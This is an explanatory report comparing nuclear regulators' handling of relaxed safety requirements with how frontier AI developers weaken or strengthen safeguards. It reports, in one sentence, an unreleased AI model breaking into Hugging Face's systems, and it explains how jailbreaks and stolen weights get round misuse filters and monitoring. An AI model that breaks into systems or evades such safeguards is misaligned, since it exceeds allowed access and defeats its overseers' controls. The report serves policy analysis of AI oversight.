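| | First extension | Second extension |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted repair time | from 10 to 21 days | from 21 to 62 days |
| Request | December 21, 2016 | December 30, 2016 |
| Approval | December 23, 2016 | January 4, 2017 |
| Main basis | compensatory measures | risk analysis |
| Purpose | continue repairs and study the failure | complete repairs and testing |

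The reactor ran for 57 days without the generator, according to Randazzo (2017), in *Palo Verde Nuclear Plant Still Ran After Backup*.

The main safety question was whether the same fault could also disable the other generator. The earlier blackout example, whose figures are invented and are not Palo Verde's, shows how much depends on the answer. With one generator already broken and its fault known to be unique, a grid failure damages the core if the other generator fails to start (0.02) and the operators find no other power (0.1):

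0.03 per year × 0.02 × 0.1 = 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year

In that example, the chance of losing both generators was 0.002. One generator fails in 2% of attempts, so when it does, the other fails as well one time in ten (0.002 ÷ 0.02). An analyst who doesn't yet know why the first one broke should use something closer to that figure:

0.03 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year

With two working generators, the core damage frequency was 6 × 10⁻⁶. Over the 52 days beyond the original ten, the added probability of core damage is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ if the fault is unique and 4 × 10⁻⁵ if the cause is still unknown. The first is a little below 10⁻⁵ and the second is well above it, so the case for an extension depends heavily on what engineers have learned about the failure.

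On December 20, five days after the failure, the company told the NRC that it still intended to find the root cause and check the plant's other generators. The NRC gave its first approval three days later. Only the second approval formally required the company to shut down the reactor if the cause turned out to threaten the surviving generator, although the cause was, if anything, less certain at the time of the first.

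### The dissent and its resolution

Troy Pruett, who oversaw the NRC's inspectors at Palo Verde and other western plants, filed two formal dissents, arguing that both approvals departed from the agency's regulations, procedures and practices. A panel of NRC staff reviewed the dissents. One member came from Pruett's nominees, and management picked three others. The panel reported on June 5, 2017, and the director of the NRC's reactor licensing office made the final decision on June 28.

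A majority of the panel concluded that the NRC had been right to approve the extensions, but the panel was not unanimous. Its report also contained 18 observations, which Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, summarized. Several are serious:

- Staff guidance told reviewers not to even consider more than 14 days with a generator out of service, and the NRC had not explained why it set this aside.
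- The first approval did not adequately document how the staff had assessed common-cause failure, or why 21 days was acceptable.
- The staff did not independently check the company's risk calculation before the first approval.
- The company's risk model assumed that no other safety equipment would be out for testing or maintenance, but the plant's commitments did not fully rule this out.
- For the second extension, the staff used a method that the NRC's review plan reserved for permanent changes.

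If the surviving generator fails to start 2% of the time and is out for maintenance another 1% of the time, assuming no maintenance lowers the calculated blackout risk by a third. That assumption would be fair if the plant had promised not to do maintenance on that generator, because the promise would be a compensatory measure and its effect would belong in the model.

The panel also compared the case with one at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, whose owner had asked in June 2015 for up to 65 days to repair one of two generators. The NRC refused, citing the same guidance it later cited when it approved Palo Verde's request. The panel found no discernible difference between the two requests. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, counted four NRC decisions that contradicted the approval, two of them about Palo Verde's reactors.

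Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, could not understand how the panel had found so many faults and still supported the decision. A poorly documented decision can still be safe, but an outsider has little basis for telling whether this one was, given the unexplained exception to the 14-day limit and the opposite result at a similar plant. In addition, the head of the office whose staff had approved the extensions had the final say.

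The dissent came too late to affect the repairs. On January 23, 2017, Roy Mathew petitioned the NRC to withdraw both approvals, but the first had already expired.

### Principles, evidence and pressure

Neither case ended in an accident, but that is only weak evidence that the decisions were sound. Even if the NRC had underestimated the risk of core damage at Davis-Besse by a factor of a hundred, the plant would still have had a 99.95% chance of getting through the seven weeks without it.

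At Davis-Besse the worst problem was inadequate evidence. No way of weighing the principles could have revealed a cavity under the insulation, and the staff's beliefs about boric acid were wrong. They could still have recognized how little they knew, and in September they did, but they then accepted the delay without obtaining the missing inspection.

At Palo Verde everyone could see what had broken, and the company had to ask for permission to keep running. If the NRC had done nothing, the reactor would have had to shut down after ten days. This rightly put the burden of proof on the company and gave the agency a chance to add the shutdown condition. The weakness was that the staff departed from their own 14-day limit and from a recent refusal in a similar case without recording a reason.

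Pressure to decide quickly affected both cases. At Palo Verde the NRC took two days over the first request and five over the second, with Christmas and New Year in between. At Davis-Besse the staff had almost four months after the August notice, but they negotiated the final terms in about two days, with a shutdown order already drafted. In each case, refusing would certainly have cost the company money right away, but would have reduced the probability of an accident only slightly. The NRC can't remove that pressure, but it can choose some limits before a plant needs an answer. The 14-day limit on reviews was one of these, but it failed at Palo Verde because the staff could set it aside without explaining why.

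## What the record since 1998 shows

At Davis-Besse and Palo Verde, the NRC had to decide quickly about an unexpected problem at a single plant. Most plants use Regulatory Guide 1.174 more routinely, through standard programs that the NRC approves once and the plant then runs for years. Supporters credit the guide with keeping risk increases small, directing effort to the equipment that matters, and making plants safer. There is decent evidence that the calculated risk increases the NRC approved have been small, some evidence that effort has shifted to the equipment that matters, and very little evidence that the guide itself has made plants safer.

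### How many plants use it

Zoulis (2022), in *Expansion and Use of Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations*, reported that by early 2022 all 93 operating American reactors had approval to set their own test intervals. Only 27 had approval for either of two newer programs, which cover repair times and the special requirements for safety equipment. Both programs have spread quickly since. The table's totals for these two programs come from NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, and its figure for fire protection comes from NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020).

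| Program | What a plant may do | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Test intervals | Choose how often to run most required tests | All 93, early 2022 |
| Repair times | Extend some repairs to as long as 30 days, depending on what else is out of service | 65 approved, 6 pending, September 2025 |
| Equipment categories (section 50.69) | Relax special requirements for safety equipment that has little effect on risk, and add some for ordinary equipment that has a large effect | 67 approved, 6 pending, September 2025 |
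| Fire protection (NFPA 805) | Replace fixed fire rules with a risk-based standard | About half the fleet, 2020 |

Plants can also use risk analysis to choose which pipe welds to inspect. Older inspection programs used fixed criteria or a random sample.

Of the 71 applications the NRC received for the repair-time program, it had approved 65 and was still reviewing six. All 73 applications for equipment categories had likewise been approved or were under review. Unless the agency leaves withdrawn applications out of its count, it has approved every application it has decided in both programs. The reviews may still be rigorous, because a licensee can meet the staff before applying and fix a weak application during the review, but the record makes it hard to tell what would fail. One-off requests sometimes fail, as one from the owner of D.C. Cook did in 2015.

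An approval covers the program, not the changes a plant later makes under it, so these counts don't show how many requirements plants have relaxed. Some plants, like Callaway, have relaxed very few.

### How large the approved increases are

The NRC's status report doesn't add up the risk increases from these approvals, so an outsider has to find their sizes in individual cases. Some are extremely small. In March 2022 the NRC exempted a licensee from part of a rule on accidents in which the control rods fail to shut down the reactor. The rule required a separate backup system to start the emergency feedwater pumps, which supply water to the steam generators. The licensee wanted to retire the system because it was unreliable and the vendor no longer supported it.

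Zoulis describes two calculations by NRC staff. In the first, the plant loses its normal feedwater, and then both the main shutdown system and its backup fail. The staff assumed that this always damages the core, and got a frequency of about 10⁻¹⁰ per year. In the second, the backup shuts the reactor down, but the emergency feedwater doesn't start automatically and the operators fail to start it by hand. The staff got a frequency of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ per year for this case. The total is less than 1/5,000 of the Region III limit.

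Nobody could confirm a frequency that low from experience. Some reviewers also worried that a single fault might disable both the main shutdown system and the normal automatic start of the emergency feedwater. The second calculation covers this by assuming that the automatic start fails. The conclusion doesn't depend on an accurate number, because the change would still be in Region III if the true figure were a thousand times higher.

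Fire protection involved larger changes. A plant that switches to NFPA 805 has to compare its risk with the risk it would have if it followed the fixed fire rules. About half of the plants that switched reported a net reduction in risk, according to NEI, and some others reported increases within the guide's limits. NEI estimates that the combined effect was a risk reduction of roughly 50%.

The calculated risk increases that the NRC approved seem to have been small, as expected, since it doesn't normally consider larger ones. The delay at Davis-Besse was an exception, though it wasn't an ordinary license change. The combined increase is less certain, because a plant can use all four programs at once.

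### Whether effort went to what matters

Fire protection again provides the best evidence. Plants that switched to the new standard had to examine their equipment as installed, and most did so without relying on their old exemptions from the fire rules. Almost all then made physical modifications that lowered their CDF, so the risk analysis led these licensees to spend money on safety as well as save it.

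The feedwater exemption is an example of the opposite adjustment, because it let the plant stop maintaining an unreliable system that had almost no effect on calculated risk. The NRC finished its review in under ten weeks and used far fewer staff hours than on similar requests outside the streamlined process. But the reviewers spent a lot of time debating how much defense in depth such a minor change required, and Zoulis recommended workshops with real examples to help them agree.

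For equipment categories, the useful evidence would be a count of components moved in each direction. If plants relaxed requirements for thousands of parts and tightened them for only a handful, the program would mainly be saving money. That could still be worthwhile, but it would be a weaker argument than the industry's, which is that the program focuses attention on the most important equipment.

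Industry bodies have mostly documented the savings. EPRI's *Lessons Learned From Implementing RI-IST Programs* (2000) drew on pilot programs for risk-informed equipment testing and concluded that such programs could improve a plant's finances while maintaining or improving safety. NEI reports that the average refueling shutdown is now a third as long as in the 1990s, partly because risk-informed programs let plants do more maintenance while the reactor runs. The NRC expects its 2026 proposal to save $1.86 billion, but that estimate is for the whole package, which also covers matters such as siting and emergency planning. None of these figures show how the saved money and time were used.

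Official evaluations have looked mainly at how the NRC uses risk information. In the title of a 1999 report, GAO said the agency needed a strategy for this, and the NRC was still reporting to Congress on its response eight years later (NRC, 2007). An outside contractor, Scientech, carried out the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC's Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2006), and NRC officials agreed with its findings. *Status of Recommendations* (Dingbaum, July 2008) listed one recommendation as closed and another as still awaiting action. GAO later recommended that the NRC examine whether to require PRA for natural hazards, according to Power Magazine.

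The broadest review was NUREG-2150, published in 2012 by a task force led by Commissioner Apostolakis. It proposed a single framework for managing risk across everything the NRC regulates, with a consistent role for defense in depth. The Commission decided in 2016 to keep its existing approach. These evaluations can show whether the agency applies its methods consistently, but they don't measure whether the guide reduced accidents or near misses.

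### The fall in calculated risk

The industry's main evidence on safety is the average CDF, which NEI says has fallen tenfold since the early 1990s. NEI attributes the fall mainly to risk-informed programs, better equipment performance and plant improvements, and adds that better PRA models have given a clearer picture of the risk.

That last cause is a problem for the comparison, because a better model can lower the CDF without any change to the plant. For example, the revision at Watts Bar cut the plant's calculated accident risk from about 13 times that of Sequoyah, which has the same design and owner, to twice, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The starting figures are also rough, since EPRI's *Safety and Operational Benefits of Risk-Informed Initiatives* (2008) acknowledges that some of the PRAs from the early 1990s were relatively simple.

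NEI addressed this problem in a separate study. Its analysts ran the NRC's risk models for six types of reactor twice each, once with recent data and once with data from before the risk-informed programs. Because the models stayed the same, only the frequency of disturbances and the performance of equipment could affect the result. The last column, added for this report, gives the factor by which the present CDF would rise if a plant used the largest increase that Region II allows, 10⁻⁵.

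| Reactor type | CDF with old data | CDF with recent data | Improvement | Effect of adding 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse four-loop | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Combustion Engineering | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 times | 1.8 times |
| General Electric BWR-4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 times | 3.1 times |
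| General Electric BWR-5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 times | 3.5 times |
| General Electric BWR-6 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 times | 2.0 times |

The average improvement is a factor of 4.3, which is good evidence that equipment became more reliable and disturbances became rarer. Whether an increase is "small" depends on the plant. At the BWR-4 and BWR-5, an increase of 10⁻⁵ would more than cancel three decades of improvement.

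NEI calls the result the impact of risk-informed initiatives, which goes too far because the study compares two periods and the result also reflects everything else that changed between them. One input, how often equipment is out of service for testing and maintenance, is fairly directly connected to the guide. It got slightly worse, which NEI attributes mainly to longer permitted repair times and more maintenance while the reactor is running. NEI argues, reasonably, that a drop in failures more than made up for this, but that drop has many possible causes.

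The timing makes it harder to credit the guide. Here are the measures for which a figure from around 1998 or 2000 is available:

| Measure | Start | Around 1998–2000 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns per year | 285 (1988) | 80 (1998) | 44 (2018) |
| Share of possible output that plants could deliver | 62.7% (1980) | 91.1% (2000) | 93.4% (2018) |
| Average CDF, relative to about 2007 | 5 (1992) | 1.7 (2000) | 1 (about 2007) |

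The first two rows come from NEI. The third follows from EPRI's statement that CDF had fallen nearly fivefold since 1992 and nearly 40% since 2000. In every row, most of the improvement came before the guide could have had much effect. Most approvals under the two newer programs came later still, after NEI published its study.

NEI's list of risk-informed activities also covers much more than the guide. It includes the Maintenance Rule and the studies of plant weaknesses that the NRC requested in the late 1980s. Those activities used risk analysis to find and fix problems. Their success is a good argument for doing PRA, but it is little evidence that plants should be able to relax requirements based on the results. NRC staff noticed a similar leap in reasoning in a 2001 EPRI paper, which they said appeared to promote "a direct linkage" between better performance and the use of risk information.

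Other changes happened over the same years. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1980 to inspect plants and accredit training, according to NEI's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants*. A 1988 NRC rule required plants to prepare for a complete loss of AC power. After Fukushima, plants reassessed their flood and earthquake hazards and bought portable emergency equipment.

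The NRC's research office has given a more cautious account. In *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*, Thaggard reviewed 51 measures of safety. Eight had clearly improved, including unplanned shutdowns, radiation exposure and how often plants lose grid power. One, the time it takes to restore grid power, had worsened. Another 32 showed no trend, and most of the rest looked favorable. Thaggard found that safety had continued to improve since 2000, but by less than in the 1990s. He also noted that the large fall in CDF applies only to accidents that begin inside the plant. Earthquakes and other external hazards can add a lot to the total, and the uncertainty about them remains large.

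### Near misses

Precursors, the near misses from which Wheatley and colleagues estimated accident rates, are closer to direct evidence. NRC staff screen every event report that plants have to file and, as NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains, analyze two kinds of event. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of grid power, they calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A fault counts as a precursor if it raised that probability by at least 10⁻⁶, and either kind of event is "important" at 10⁻⁴.

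The threshold for disturbances is higher at some plants. In March 2024 a transformer caught fire at Waterford in Louisiana and the reactor shut down. The staff put the chance of core damage at 6 × 10⁻⁶, but the threshold there is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the fire didn't count.

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts ten precursors in 2024 and 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began. It reports no statistically significant increase in any of nine categories, and a decrease in one, boiling-water reactors. Hunter concluded that nothing indicated rising risk from the "cumulative impact" of risk-informed programs.

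This is useful evidence against a dramatic decline in safety, but a moderate one could easily have escaped notice. If the yearly number of precursors had doubled steadily over the decade, a standard trend test on 74 events would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. The decrease at boiling-water reactors is weak evidence for the same sort of reason. It was right at the usual 5% threshold for significance, and with nine independent tests there would be a 37% chance of at least one such result even if nothing had changed. (The categories overlap, so the true chance is somewhat different.)

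Hunter also tracks the total risk from all precursors, which is even harder to interpret because two losses of grid power account for about 65% of the ten-year total. Without them, the total would have been about a third as large, even with the same equipment and rules.

Emergency diesel generators are the most worrying category. They were involved in 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, tying the record for any three-year period, although the trend over the full decade isn't statistically significant. In 2024, six of the ten precursors involved a diesel generator or the ventilation of its room. Causes included a failed gasket and a failed electrical part. Several of the faults lasted about three months, and one lasted 274 days.

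Plants can now adjust tests and repair times for diesel generators, among other machines, and the recent rise coincides with the spread of the newer programs. That justifies looking further, but it doesn't show that the programs caused the rise. The previous peak was in 1990–1992, before the guide existed. Hunter reports totals for the whole fleet, so linking the rise to relaxed requirements would require checking whether requirements had changed for the generators that failed.

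The NRC's performance ratings are less informative. About 75% of reactors were in the top category in the first year of the current system, which began in 2000, and all of them were at the end of 2019. For 2025, 90 of 95 were, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). But the NRC set the threshold for many of its indicators so that about 95% of plants would have passed in 1997–1998, so the ratings mostly identify a few poor performers. Counts of serious events can hardly fall further, because the yearly average has been almost zero for more than 25 years, according to the NRC.

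### Why accidents can't settle the question

No American power reactor has suffered core damage since the NRC issued the guide. With about 100 reactors running for 28 years, that is roughly 2,800 reactor-years. Suppose every one of them had carried an extra risk of 10⁻⁵ per year for the whole period, the most that Region II allows:

2,800 × 0.00001 = 0.028 extra accidents

There would still have been a 97% chance of no extra accident. Even if every reactor had been at the guide's limit on total CDF, 10⁻⁴, the chance of no core damage during the period would have been 76%. So the absence of accidents doesn't show whether the guide made plants safer, changed nothing, or made every plant somewhat more dangerous.

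A comparison between plants would be more informative, but no group remains that has avoided risk-informed changes altogether, because every operating reactor can set its own test intervals. About half the fleet kept the old fire rules, but comparing those plants with the ones that switched to NFPA 805 is unreliable because licensees chose which group to be in. A plant with many old fire problems had more reason to switch and more room to improve, so a larger fall in its risk wouldn't show what the standard would have done at other plants.

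Plants began setting their own test intervals in different years, which offers a partial way around this. Researchers could compare how often valves and pumps failed before and after each plant's approval, using plants not yet approved as the comparison group. Component failures are much more common than precursors, and Idaho National Laboratory's *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Analysis and Trend Summary* draws on component studies that the laboratory updates every other year. Researchers would need to know which components each plant had actually begun to test less often, and to allow for the possibility that well-run plants were approved first.

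## How AI developers change their safeguards now

A nuclear licensee needs the NRC's approval to relax its most important requirements. The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly make such decisions themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that describes the dangerous capabilities the company watches for and the protections it plans to have when a model acquires them. These frameworks are the companies' closest equivalent to a licensing basis, but each company wrote its own and can change it.

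### Four ways to relax a safeguard

An AI safeguard is a measure that limits harm from an AI model. A common one is a misuse filter, often a second AI model (a classifier) that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Suppose a filter blocks 1 in 200 harmless biology questions and misses 1 in 100 attempts to get help with a weapon. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) If the developer makes the filter less sensitive, it might block only 1 in 1,000 harmless questions but miss 3 in 100 dangerous attempts. Most users would notice only a better product, but three times as many dangerous attempts would get past the filter.

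A company can also keep the filter for the public and exempt users it has vetted, such as vaccine researchers. Anthropic described this vetting in 2024 as a "compensating control" (Anthropic, 2026), which is similar to the NRC's idea of a compensatory measure. How well it compensates depends on how many malicious users pass the vetting. If 200 people a year attempt misuse through ordinary accounts and the filter misses 1%, two succeed. Exempting 2,000 vetted researchers adds 0.2 successes a year if one in 10,000 is malicious, but two if one in 1,000 is, which doubles the total. Stolen accounts would add more, because the thief gets the exemption too.

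Lowering a security or monitoring requirement is harder for outsiders to notice. Security matters most for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters.

Finally, a company can rewrite its framework. This may not change any protection immediately, but it changes what the company has promised to do about later models.

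In the nuclear cases, the plant stayed much the same while the requirement changed. AI companies release a more capable model every few months, so the risk can rise even if they leave every safeguard unchanged. A filter that misses 1 in 100 attempts to get help with weapons may be good enough for a model that could give little such help, but far too weak for its successor.

### Who approves a change

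Anthropic has the most detailed procedure. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy itself. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a log of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

Anthropic handles changes to individual safeguards through Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the current protections and the company's estimate of the remaining risk. The company must then keep the protections as described or report noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

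That clause is the part of the policy closest to the guide's fourth principle, and it distinguishes lasting changes from temporary ones. But Anthropic does not define a significant increase, and the public may not learn of a change until months after it happens. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that can automate AI research to a degree the policy specifies, and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The trust can request a review at other times, and it approves the reviewers. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. However, they receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so the company may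 already have acted by the time they do. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about what a model can do and whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees the process. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that the framework generally leaves out how sure the company must be that a safeguard works, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

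OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which serves legal purposes. When the company published it in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI formally reviews the legal document at least once a year. Its heads of safety systems and information security and its general counsel are among those who can propose updates, according to BlockPort's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

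Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe enough, before it broadly releases a model with critical capabilities. An internal governance body reviews and approves the safety case, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. The company's rules are set out in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). An analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports the framework's higher security standard but describes its new governance section as thin. It finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

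So at all three companies, the organization that wants the change also assesses and approves it. Outsiders can comment on some decisions but can't block them. This resembles how nuclear licensees make changes under section 50.59 without prior NRC approval, except that an NRC inspector may later examine those changes.

### When a competitor's safeguards are weaker

OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked this provision to growing competitive pressure. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks in the world had changed, and it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe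 harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. It can justify going ahead partly by "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The company also has to explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

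The policy also includes commitments that depend on competitors being careful or far behind. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, delaying both development and release until it does.

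ConductAtlas reports that Google DeepMind considers its security measures fully beneficial only if other developers adopt them too. That position could become a reason to relax the measures, but it isn't a rule for doing so.

The marginal argument is right that refusing to give dangerous help prevents little harm if anyone can get the same help from another company's model. The problem is the baseline, as it was for the leak-test interval. Suppose one developer weakens a filter, a second relaxes its own because the first one's model is already available, and a third then points to both. The second and third steps each look small, but together the companies have removed a protection that all of them had. The NRC limits this problem by looking at a plant's total risk as well as the increase, and it doesn't let a plant justify a higher risk by pointing to a riskier plant. OpenAI's condition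 that it stay more protective than the competitor slows the decline but doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers it must be able to stop from stealing model weights under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. ASL-3 is a set of protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

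Anthropic called the revision minor and gave its reasons in the changelog. Its weapons scenario involves large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which the company thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets around the filters) than from theft. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal the model. Theft generally doesn't matter for the risk that AI systems sabotage the company's own research.

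Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that the company had quietly weakened a requirement just before having to meet it. The public could not tell whether Anthropic had narrowed the standard because its analysis had changed or because the old standard was too hard to meet. The timing doesn't prove that the company would have failed the old standard, and the revision did not by itself remove any lock or access control.

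The published reasoning is also incomplete because it compares how likely theft and jailbreaks are, but not how long the harm from each would last. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but nobody can recall weights that a thief has posted online. Theft also defeats all four layers of protection that the company had planned against misuse: access controls, real-time filters, later monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. These layers depend on people using the model through Anthropic, so an insider who copies the weights bypasses them, much as a ruptured steam generator tube bypasses the containment. The changelog gives no estimate of how much the narrower standard raised the risk, and no account of what would make up for it.

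### Rewriting the frameworks

OpenAI had relaxed its own framework a month earlier, when it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other parts of its safety work were better suited to handling it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed out that the framework's first version had set a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. He accepted that many problems with persuasion need a response from society, but thought OpenAI was still responsible for its part.

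This was a change of scope, like leaving a hazard out of a probabilistic risk assessment, so the strength of the case depends entirely on whether the hazard belongs elsewhere.

Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The new version replaced that commitment with public goals, regular Risk Reports and the promises described above that depend on competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

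That concession weakens the argument for changing the rule when Anthropic did. The company could have kept the commitment and added an exception for the case it feared, with a test for recognizing that case. On the other hand, the old policy required Anthropic to specify protections for capabilities that nobody had seen yet, and the company said its lists of controls had proved too rigid. In Time magazine's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that without fixed thresholds that trigger a halt, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Nuclear plants have a similar problem with many small changes that each fall in Region III.

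A later revision shows how much can depend on a definition. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified when it would consider AI research automated. One test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed because of AI tools. The policy gives an example in which computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one:

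9 × 9 = 81 times per year

Now suppose that progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 per year without AI tools, and the tools bring it back up to 9. The tools have doubled the speed from what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. This does not cross the threshold under the July revision because, according to Anthropic, the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and here the pace is only holding steady.

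The reasoning is fair for that purpose, but the same threshold also determines when a model counts as "highly capable" and therefore must have outside review. A model that does half the work of AI research seems like a good reason for outside review, whether or not the field is speeding up. The same revision requires Anthropic to show the fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all employees with regular clearance. Anthropic wanted to keep sensitive details from spreading as it grew, so it weakened one safeguard (internal criticism) to strengthen another (secrecy).

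Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on how the policy changed since the previous report, which makes the revisions easy to find. The section doesn't provide a measured comparison of the risk under the old and new rules, which a nuclear licensee would have to supply.

### Tightening in the autumn of 2026

Companies also strengthen safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level, both during development and before release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly two days later, after significantly strengthening protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

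The added protections don't show that overall risk fell, since the model was also more dangerous than earlier ones. In mid-August, OpenAI had also said it was rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

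On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Separately, it postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted that delay (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

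Anthropic had been improving its ability to attack its own filters. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in early October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the results of its public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. Better attacks make a company more likely to notice that a filter falls short, so this work may have contributed to the pause.

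The pause is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay without a legal order. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the financial penalty was smaller than one might expect, at least at first. She also noted that AI safety advocates were increasingly criticizing the company. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had called the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

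Amodei's announcement did not give a measurable standard for the classifiers, so when Anthropic resumes general releases, outsiders may struggle to tell whether the classifiers improved enough or the company accepted a lower standard. Evaluators from METR and two other organizations might be able to tell, because they now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

### What the law requires

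California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. A developer can therefore legally weaken its framework, as long as it explains why.

Anthropic's May 2025 change came before the law but would probably have satisfied it, because the company published the new text and its reasons on time. Anthropic might also have argued that a "minor" change was not material. The law mainly makes undisclosed changes illegal. It does not require a regulator to agree with the justification before a change takes effect.

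New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could help the public check whether a company keeps its promises. But if an audit measures a company only against its own framework, the company could pass more easily by promising less.

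The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Under the Code, a company that updates its framework has to record what changed and why, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The Code also calls for monitoring after release and for independent external assessors. METR (2025) includes both in an example framework based mainly on the Code.

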